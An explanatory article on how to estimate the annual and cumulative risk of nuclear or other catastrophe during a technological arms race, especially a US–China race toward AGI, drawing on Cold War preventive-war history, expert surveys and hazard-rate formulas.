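# Estimating annual nuclear and catastrophic risk during a technological arms race

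## What an annual risk figure for an arms race means

An annual risk figure for an arms race estimates the chance that a catastrophe, usually a nuclear war, will happen in a given year while rival states compete for a technology that could put one of them far ahead of the rest. Military officers, officials and scholars have argued about this danger since the first years of the atomic bomb. Most recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially a possible race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Much of the evidence for the method comes from nuclear history and the theory of preventive war, and the method itself has little to do with computers.

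An annual risk figure for an arms race is the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next twelve months, assuming the race has reached its dangerous stage. It does not measure how likely the race is to reach that stage. It also includes background risk, because nuclear-armed states can blunder into war without a race. A total of 2 per cent a year might include 1 percentage point of background risk, and a government deciding whether to race mostly needs to know about the other point, which the race adds.

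A risk of 2 per cent a year over a five-year race comes to about 10 per cent, but it is not equivalent to a risk of "10 per cent in all" if the race runs late. The annual figure describes a continuing risk, whose total grows because each year brings its own false alarms and crises. The single total may describe a one-off risk, which attaches to one event or decision however long the race lasts, such as a rival government's choice whether to bomb a research site. If the race takes ten years, the continuing risk comes to about 18 per cent, while the one-off risk is still 10 per cent. People who quote only the total often leave it unclear which kind of risk they mean.

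### The terms

The race window, also called the breakout period, is the time when one side is close to a decisive technological advantage and its rivals can still act to stop it. It closes when the leader succeeds, when the project fails, or when the rivals catch up or lose the means to interfere. Its start is harder to date. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the American research organisation RAND, includes debate over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself.

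A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly counts as a decisive advantage here. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone could achieve this, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make the same point in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, where they say that a 95 per cent effective first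 strike changes little, since it would leave 25 of 500 warheads.

The annual risk figure depends less than one might expect on whether a decisive advantage is possible. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they merely perceive a severe enough threat, so a period of the race can be dangerous even if no one can gain a decisive advantage.

A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10 million people. This threshold excludes most conventional wars and perhaps a nuclear exchange confined to remote military targets. An estimate that uses a lower threshold will be higher for that reason alone. The hazard rate is the expected number of catastrophes per year at a given moment, and the window probability is the chance of at least one catastrophe during the window.

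An estimate also needs to separate preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though it expects peace for now. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy will strike within hours or days. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, describes American planning for pre-emption. Commanders wanted the option of hitting Soviet nuclear forces and command centres first if they received warning of an impending Soviet attack, and the first integrated US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included that option. An arms race can produce both kinds of attack in sequence, with a preventive strike on a laboratory followed by a crisis in which each side fears the other's missiles and is tempted to pre-empt.

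### Converting between annual and cumulative figures

If the hazard rate h stays constant over a window of T years, the window probability P is

P = 1 − exp(−h × T)

The formula comes from dividing a window of length T into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without a catastrophe is 1 minus the hazard rate h times the length of the slice, and the chance of getting through the whole window is the product of these chances. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−h × T), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − exp(−h × T).

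At a hazard rate of 0.02 a year for five years, h × T is 0.10. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−0.10), or 0.905, so the window probability is 9.5 per cent. This is slightly below 10 per cent because adding up the annual rates counts a window with two catastrophes twice.

Solving for the hazard rate gives h = −ln(1 − P) / T. A 10 per cent probability over a five-year window gives h = 0.105 / 5 = 0.021, or about 2.1 per cent a year.

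At this scale, multiplying the hazard rate by the number of years gives almost the same answer. Multiplication fails when the risk is high. For a hazard rate of 0.5 a year over five years, it gives 250 per cent, while the formula gives 92 per cent. The hazard rate is also close to the annual probability only when both are small; a hazard rate of 0.5 a year means a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. If the hazard rate varies during the window, the formula still holds with the average rate in place of h.

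In the reverse conversion, a one-off risk of 10 per cent spread over five years becomes 2.1 per cent a year. This is harmless until somebody applies the annual figure to a window of a different length, which misstates the original risk.

### The chain of events

An estimate starts with a short chain of events. One state's project nears success, and a rival learns of it while there is still time to act. The rival then attacks the project, or the two governments enter a crisis without an attack, and the conflict becomes nuclear. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the probabilities multiply. If detection, attack and escalation each had a 50% chance, a project nearing success would lead to nuclear war by this route one time in eight. There are two other risks outside this chain. One is the background risk of nuclear war, which the tension of a race may raise. The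 other is that the technology itself could kill on a vast scale without any war, for instance if its makers lost control of it.

- The project nears success and the race window opens, for a length of T years.
- A rival detects the project in time (detection probability, d).
- The rival attacks it by force (attack probability, s), or a crisis begins without an attack.
- The fighting becomes a nuclear catastrophe (escalation probability, e).
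- Alongside runs the background risk (b), the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe with no race. A crisis multiplier (m) scales it up or down, and crises that begin without an attack on the project count here.
- Also alongside runs the risk from the technology itself.

### Where the idea of a dangerous window came from

The United States had the first such window, from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Some Americans argued that it should use them before the Soviet Union built its own. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this argument through the armed forces. The board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported in December 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country should revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the President's attention. General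 Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy building a force to destroy America had already committed an act of war, so destroying that force would be defence. The Air Force removed Anderson in 1950 for publicly recommending preventive war, shortly after Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, had made a similar speech. President Truman, who later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", never made preventive war official policy.

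That whole argument depended on when the monopoly would end, which nobody knew. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) notes that the Soviet test ended it in 1949, sooner than almost all predictions. An estimator in 1946 would probably have made the window too long.

American plans from the early 1960s included a second window for attack. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 National Security Council meeting at which military and intelligence leaders gave President Kennedy an assessment of plans for a surprise nuclear attack. According to the magazine, some high Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have outright missile superiority in late 1963, perhaps enough for a successful first strike. Writers on the period use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" loosely. The magazine calls the plans pre-emptive,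 but a plan based on a growing lead and a favourable year follows the logic of preventive war.

By the late 1970s it was the Americans who feared an attack. Their analysts expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles in their silos, using as few as 210 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles. Replacements would not arrive until the mid to late 1980s, and some argued that until then Moscow could attack or, more plausibly, bully the United States. The phrase "window of vulnerability" dates from this debate. Critics answered that the rest of the American force could still destroy most of the Soviet economy. Those making the argument replied that no president would order such a retaliation while the Soviet Union kept enough missiles to destroy American cities.

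Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the premise against Soviet archives. American intelligence had estimated the accuracy of the improved Soviet missiles (the radius within which half the warheads land) at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on their own flight tests. On Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. So the window never opened, although official estimates had given dates and figures for it. Belief in it still helped to justify a new generation of American missiles and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. A risk estimate should account for false beliefs of this kind because governments act on them.

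The next version concerned molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building products atom by atom with machines that could copy themselves. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, described the window in roughly its modern form. A race would begin once the technology looked reachable with perhaps five years of effort. A state that won outright would then have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that suppressed competitors. Gubrud doubted that any state would gain such a lead, since nuclear weapons would remain a deterrent for a long time, and expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time. But Gubrud also thought that a confrontation between rough equals, with arsenals that could double repeatedly, would favor whoever moved first. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, also warned of a fast arms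 race ending in global war, and named development time as a major variable.

Gubrud's paper already mentioned artificial general intelligence, and the literature on AI has adopted its argument with few changes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led states to preventive war, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly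 and rapidly improving itself.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war "low in absolute terms", but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States faced a similar temptation in the late 1940s, when it had a nuclear monopoly. A risk estimate whose window ends when the leader succeeds leaves out attacks to preserve a monopoly.

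### What depends on the figure, and what it rests on

The figure is most directly useful for deciding whether to race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks. In such a model, a higher window probability strengthens the case for holding back, at least if holding back makes the window shorter or less dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war and nuclear instability among their reasons not to race. Rendall and colleagues object that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American sprint, seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese preventive war, which amounts to setting the probability of such a war to zero in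 the estimate.

The figure also matters for agreements between states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative catastrophic risks to a series of game models of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Patell and Guest propose that the United States find credible ways to promise not to threaten other states' survival. Such promises would require sacrifices, and how much is worth giving up depends on how much they reduce the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the danger as a deterrent, arguing that no state will bid for dominance if every state expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. If so, a high attack probability could go with a low window probability, because few governments would start the chain of events.

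History provides too few race windows to estimate how often they end in catastrophe. The Cold War offers perhaps three candidates (the atomic monopoly, the expected missile superiority of 1963 and the window of vulnerability), and none ended in nuclear war. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all three without nuclear war would have been 73 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 97 per cent. The record is barely enough to distinguish between these two levels of risk, and one of the three windows was imaginary. Every annual figure for a race therefore comes from a model whose inputs are matters of judgement, only some of which history can inform. Patell and Guest note that authors differ "dramatically" on how likely preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. With everything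 else equal, the same formula would produce very different risks from those two judgements.

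## The annual risk of nuclear war without the race

Estimators have three kinds of evidence about the background risk b: the years that have passed without a nuclear war, the crises that could have ended in one, and the opinions of experts and practised forecasters.

### The record since 1949

There has been no nuclear war since the American monopoly ended in 1949. That puts a ceiling on the annual risk, because a very high risk would probably have produced a war by now. If the risk is the same every year and equals p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that would make such a run only 5 per cent likely:

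p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n years without a nuclear war, the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual risk is roughly 3/n. The 37 years from 1949 to 1986 give a bound of about 8 per cent. By 2026 the run had reached 77 years and the bound had fallen to 3.8 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent would take about 300 years in total without a nuclear war.

The starting date matters little. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event becomes much more likely, which for nuclear war is when a second country gets the bomb. Starting in 1955, on the view that mutual deterrence began about then, raises the bound only to 4.1 per cent.

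The record of years without nuclear war sets no lower bound on the annual risk, since a risk of zero would produce the same record. It also does little to distinguish between low levels of risk. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought those two levels equally likely in 1949 should now favour the lower one by only two to one.

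A best estimate from the record requires a prior, meaning a belief about the risk held before looking at the data. The simplest prior treats every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. It leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event next year at 1/(N + 2) after N years without one. With 77 such years, that is 1/79, or 1.3 per cent. But the same prior gives a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year, and few people in 1949 thought the risk was that high.

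More generally, if the prior is equivalent to having seen *a* wars in *k* years, the estimated annual risk after 77 years without a war is *a*/(*k* + 77).

| Prior belief | Starting estimate, per cent a year | Estimate after 77 quiet years, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| One war in 2 years (Laplace's rule) | 50 | 1.3 |
| Half a war in 1 year (the "Jeffreys" prior, another standard choice) | 50 | 0.64 |
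| One war in 20 years | 5 | 1.0 |
| One war in 100 years | 1 | 0.56 |
| One war in 1,000 years | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Updating on the historical record lowers the high starting estimates a lot but barely changes the lowest. The final estimate of 0.09 per cent therefore depends very little on the record, and the final estimate of 1.3 per cent results partly from an absurd prior.

Laplace's rule also has a defect when the trials are periods of time, because the answer depends on the unit of time used. After one year without an event, the rule gives a 33 per cent chance of an event in the next year if the unit is a year, and 48 per cent if it is a month. Sevilla and Erdil propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For nuclear war the choice of unit hardly matters, since after 77 years the yearly and monthly versions differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

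A deeper worry is survivorship bias, sometimes called the "anthropic shadow". People can count quiet years only if they survive them. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes this point about events that would destroy the Earth. Nobody can infer from the Earth's survival that such events are rare, because observers exist only in places that escaped them.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, defines a measure of the bias. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens and Q the chance that people survive it. By Bayes' rule, survivors looking back will find a catastrophe in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance P is larger than this by a factor of

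η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

η is very large when Q is close to zero, which makes the record useless for estimating the risk. As Q approaches 1, η also approaches 1 and the record needs little correction.

For nuclear war, Q can stand for the chance that any one person survives. Suppose the chance of a war since 1949 was one half. A war that killed 10 million people would have left more than 99 per cent of humanity alive, so η would be almost exactly 1. A war that killed one person in eight, about a billion people today, gives an η of 1.07, so the record would understate the risk by about 7 per cent. The bias becomes serious only for wars that kill most people. If nine in ten died, η would be 5.5. A war that also prevented many births would have a lower Q than its death toll suggests. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which analyses the death tolls of past wars, treats the bias as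 negligible before 1960 and larger since, because nuclear weapons made a war that affects all of humanity possible. It is right about the direction, but with a threshold of 10 million deaths, many of the wars in question would leave billions of people to record them, and the correction is small compared with the effect of the prior.

### Crises that stopped short of war

A year in which war nearly broke out provides different evidence about the annual risk than a year in which nothing happened. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021) illustrates this with Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, causing a fire that brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten had pierced a fuel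 tank. An analyst could have seen the danger before the crash by multiplying these rates by the chance of a fire and the chance that a fire would be fatal.

Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, applied the method to nuclear war in 2008. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes the chain, which covers only crises over Cuba:

1. An event occurs that could start a major crisis. Hellman put the rate at 6 per cent a year, or three in fifty years.
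2. The event does lead to a major crisis (33 per cent).
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis (10 to 50 per cent).
4. The use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives a risk of between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year that a nuclear weapon is used. If half of such uses led to full-scale war, the risk of full-scale war would be 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman called the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. The lower end of the range is also uncertain, because the 2021 chapter gives the lower end of the third step as 1 per cent, which would reduce the risk of nuclear use to 0.02 per cent a year.

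Hellman's better-known figure of 1 per cent a year rests on a simpler argument. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), submitted to a study that Congress had ordered, estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. Ten per cent a year is too high, because the chance of surviving sixty years at that rate is less than 1 in 500. A tenth of a per cent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 per cent, meaning anywhere from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Hellman reports that he informally asked about a thousand people over ten years whether they agreed with the two limits, and that the vast majority agreed with both.

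The upper limit is sound and close to the zero-event bound. The lower limit needs more support. The 2021 chapter supports it with the argument that one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. The annual risk from such crises is their rate, 1/66 or 1.5 per cent a year, times the chance that each one ends in war. For this risk to exceed 0.1 per cent a year, that chance has to be at least 7 per cent.

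Participants in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 disagreed about how close it came to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, which gives an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at one in a hundred, which gives 0.015 per cent. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Later evidence favours Kennedy's estimate. None of these men knew that the Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. According to a crew member, one submarine captain ordered his nuclear torpedo armed before another officer dissuaded him. Hellman suggests that this incident alone had around a 25 per cent chance of leading to the torpedo's use, on the thin reasoning that one of the two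 officers involved wanted to fire.

So the estimate depends mostly on a single crisis. In the 2008 version, the first two steps multiply to 2 per cent a year, or one major crisis in fifty years, which is the Cuban crisis. Hellman later merged the two steps into one, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias. But one crisis is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. At 95 per cent confidence, one crisis in 66 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one every 12 years and one every 2,600 years.

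Adding more crises would help. Bennett, writing in the same volume as Hellman, thinks a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the risk, since the public record presumably misses some. He does not think case studies can yield precise estimates. Lundgren considered three routes to nuclear war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates) and used Bayes' theorem to put the expected probability over 66 years above 50 per cent. Spread evenly, that is at least 1 per cent a year. This agrees with Hellman's estimate but is not much of an independent check, because both draw on the same few decades. Fault-tree models estimate the risk of accidents by multiplying the probabilities of the steps from a false alarm to a launch.

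All these calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate has plainly varied in the past. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, in about a thousandth of the time. The assumption can still be defended for forecasts, on the grounds that nobody knows when the next such month will come and so no estimate is better than the average. The political scientist Joseph Nye objects, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, that coin tosses are the wrong model because what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely in 1962.

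Nye's objection weakens forecasts over centuries more than it weakens an estimate of b. If governments learn from each scare, the average rate may fall over time, and multiplying today's rate by a thousand years gives a meaningless result. Over five or ten years, the average is still a reasonable starting point unless something is known about those years, in which case a constant rate no longer fits. Hellman in effect abandoned the constant rate in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022). He wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once for every year of the war. Taken literally, with one bullet in six chambers, this means the annual risk rose from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent.

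### What experts and forecasters think

The third method is to ask people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It covered 110 experts with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree, and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely it was that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. Participants answered between March and May 2024, and a second survey that summer covered policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

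The median expert answered 5 per cent, which comes to 0.24 per cent a year over the 21 years to 2045. The median superforecaster answered 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent a year, and the median in a sample of 401 members of the public was 10 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1 per cent or less (at most 0.05 per cent a year) and a quarter answering 18.5 per cent or more (at least 0.97 per cent a year).

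It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters have a track record, but Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. Experts know more about the subject, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to make a career of studying it. Participants' answers were long and careful but not always consistent. The researchers had to drop at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants because it conflicted with the participant's other forecasts or written reasoning.

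An earlier project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), tried to make experts and superforecasters converge by having them argue for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* sets out the nuclear questions, the least severe of which concerned a single weapon killing more than 1,000 people. On the chance that nuclear weapons would cut the world's population by at least a tenth, the 12 nuclear experts gave medians equivalent to 0.11 or 0.12 per cent a year, and the superforecasters gave 0.05 or 0.06.

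A tenth of the population is about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold in the 2024 survey. The larger catastrophe must be less likely than the smaller one, yet the superforecasters' annual figures are almost the same for both. Superforecasters may have lowered their estimates of the risk between 2022 and 2024, or the two panels may have differed. More probably, people do not distinguish well between probabilities this small, so the second digit of any of these figures is not meaningful.

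Prompted by the war in Ukraine, a team of professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combined historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate the chance of an exchange between the two countries at about 0.38 per cent a year.

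More recent figures are less useful than their dates suggest. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from November and December 2025. In the survey, 78 per cent expected no use of nuclear weapons in the next ten years, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. These shares of respondents cannot be converted into probabilities, because if every respondent thought the chance of nuclear use was 20 per cent, all of them would predict no use. The survey does show how quickly opinion changes. The share expecting nuclear use fell by more than half in a year, while 70 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force.

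In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'* (2026), the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at 2 per cent a year, double the 1 per cent that Gross attributed to serious experts in the twentieth century. Gross cited the collapse of arms control treaties, the spread of nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. Gross said 2 per cent a year meant a mean lifetime of about 35 years, but that is the half-life, the time by which war becomes as likely as not. The mean wait is 50 years. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026), in which Gross and two other laureates repeated the message in July, correctly gives a half-life of 34 years. The 2 per cent estimate is one person's adjustment to an older round number, and deserves less weight than a survey.

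| Forecast | Event | Per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 0.68 |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2 |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 tournament | A tenth of humanity killed | 0.11–0.12 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | A tenth of humanity killed | 0.05–0.06 |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35 |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear exchange | 0.38 |
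| Experts, 2024 survey | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 survey | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05 |
| Public, 2024 survey | More than 10 million deaths | 0.50 |
| David Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2 |

The first two rows come from the review of older surveys by Williams and colleagues. The 2005 experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, which was the more likely outcome if they were right. Forecasters of nuclear war almost never get feedback that would show whether they are accurate. Without that feedback, Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats the amount of disagreement among forecasters as some indication of the uncertainty. By that measure, b is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

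### Government estimates

American officials and their advisers also estimated the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) traces the public estimates to their source documents. They fall from 10 per cent a year at the start of the Cold War to 0.1 per cent a year in the 1980s.

The 10 per cent comes from a 1953 article on war damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND. It cannot have held for long, since at that rate the chance of getting from 1953 to 1991 without a war would have been about 2 per cent. Most of the figures for the 1960s and 1970s come from a 1972 report by Jack Greene of the Office of Civil Defense. It gives a RAND consensus of 1 per cent a year from the early 1960s and two sets of estimates from 1970. Those from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a median of 0.5 per cent and a mean of 1 per cent. Those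 from the civil defence office, whose work depended on the threat, were slightly higher, with a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 2 per cent. The figure for the 1980s, one in a thousand or less, comes from a 1983 planning guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The same compilation lists a figure of 1.05 per cent a year, obtained by spreading Kennedy's one-in-three odds over the whole Cold War. This figure is based on the Cuban crisis again, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

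For the years since the Cold War, the compilation gives 0.24 per cent a year, derived from a Coast Guard risk assessment. This matches the median expert estimate from 2024, but the derivation makes the match less impressive. The compiler took the ratio of the Coast Guard's risk scores for an attack by a state and for a transfer of weapons of mass destruction, and multiplied it by a 5 per cent annual chance of such a transfer. Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated 0.11 per cent for a war that devastated the main cities of the United States, Russia and China. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO forces, gave 1 per cent for an ordinary year and 10 per cent for 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible.

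Judging by these numbers, a risk between 0.1 and 2 per cent a year seemed plausible to people with access to secret information. Their range is no narrower than the one outsiders give, so it is not evidence that the information helped.

### A working range

A reasonable working range for b is 0.05 to 1 per cent a year. The lower end is the median superforecaster's estimate, and the upper end is Hellman's. The middle half of the experts' answers in 2024 covered the same range. The record is consistent with the whole range and many higher values, but the priors that push the estimate above 1 per cent start from risks that few people would defend. The expert median of 0.24 per cent is close to the range's geometric mean and can serve as a single central estimate. Over five years, the range implies a 0.25 to 4.9 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe, before including any added risk from the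 race.

The estimates differ partly because they define nuclear war differently. Hellman means a full-scale war between major powers, the 2024 survey counts any nuclear event with more than 10 million deaths, and the 1997 experts meant any use in combat. The surveys also cover conflicts worldwide. Experts in the 2024 survey typically attributed only 10 to 15 per cent of the risk to conflict between the United States and China, and the rest to Russia and NATO, the Korean peninsula, South Asia, the Middle East and other conflicts. If a race raised the danger only between the United States and China, the crisis multiplier m should apply only to that share of b, because multiplying all of b would overstate the effect.

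Using these forecasts for b also risks counting the race twice, because b excludes the race by definition but nobody told the forecasters to exclude it. Participants in the 2024 survey who gave high figures often mentioned new military technologies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The median expert in 2024 also saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would have multiplied the forecast of catastrophe by 2.3 if it did. Together, those medians imply that more than half of the risk lies in futures where the invasion happens. Any part of that risk that comes from rivalry over technology belongs in m.

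Suppose a forecaster puts the average risk at 0.24 per cent a year for the period to 2045, and expects a race to triple the risk for half of that period. The race then doubles the average risk, so the forecaster's answer implies a background risk of 0.12 per cent a year and a risk of 0.36 per cent a year during the race. Using 0.24 per cent as the background risk, b, and tripling it gives 0.72 per cent, twice what the forecaster believes. Estimates from history have a milder form of the same problem, because the years since 1949 include the nuclear arms race.

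## How long the dangerous period lasts and how its length enters the calculation

The total risk depends on how many years are counted. At the central background estimate of 0.24 per cent a year, the total is 1.2 per cent over five years and 3.5 per cent over fifteen. The estimator therefore needs start and end dates for the race window, which governments do not announce.

### When the window opens and closes

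The dangerous period begins when a rival state's leaders come to believe that a decisive advantage is near, even if they are mistaken. Karl Mueller, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. By this test, the American "window of vulnerability" counts as a dangerous period starting in the late 1970s, when officials began to act on the belief that the country was vulnerable, although it was not.

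For AI, the same test gives two very different opening dates. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A foreign government that believed this would already have reason to worry, which puts the opening in 2026 or earlier. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Perhaps only a visible intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, would change their minds. In that case, the window might open only a few months before the race ends.

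It can close in four ways:

- The leader achieves the advantage, and its rivals can no longer stop it.
- The rivals catch up.
- An agreement halts or slows the race, and each side believes that the other is keeping to it.
- The belief proves false, because the technology stalls or turns out not to threaten anyone's nuclear forces.

The danger can continue after a rival catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than an uncontrolled AI, the only stable outcome is that both race. If a rival draws level before either state has superintelligence, the period of the leader's advantage ends, but another dangerous period begins in which each side fears the other. The estimator should stop counting the period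 as dangerous only if the technology is no longer expected to give a decisive advantage to whoever moves next.

### The window and the leader's lead

The dangerous period may last longer than the leader's lead over its nearest rival, though people often treat the two as the same. They were about equal after 1945 because the United States had kept its bomb project officially secret until the bomb worked. The dangerous period therefore ran from the bombing of Hiroshima to the Soviet test, a little over four years. An AI race is less secret, so its dangerous period may begin long before anyone succeeds.

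A simple formula shows how the lead enters. Let w be the warning time, from the moment rivals believe a breakthrough is near to the breakthrough itself. Let v be the time the leader needs to turn the breakthrough into a decisive advantage, and L the lead. If nothing else closes the window first, its length is

T = w + min(v, L)

With two years of warning, a conversion time of eighteen months and a lead of six months, the window lasts two and a half years and closes when the rival catches up. If the lead is three years, the window lasts three and a half years and closes when the leader wins. Increasing the lead beyond eighteen months does not lengthen the window. If the rival learns of the breakthrough only afterward, the warning time w is negative and the window is shorter.

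### Continuing and one-off risk

The hazard rate will hardly stay constant through a window. For a hazard that changes over time, h(t), the window probability is

P = 1 − exp(−∫ h(t) dt)

with the integral running from the opening to the closing. The integral replaces the product h × T in the formula for a constant hazard. Extending the window can only raise P, since the hazard is never negative.

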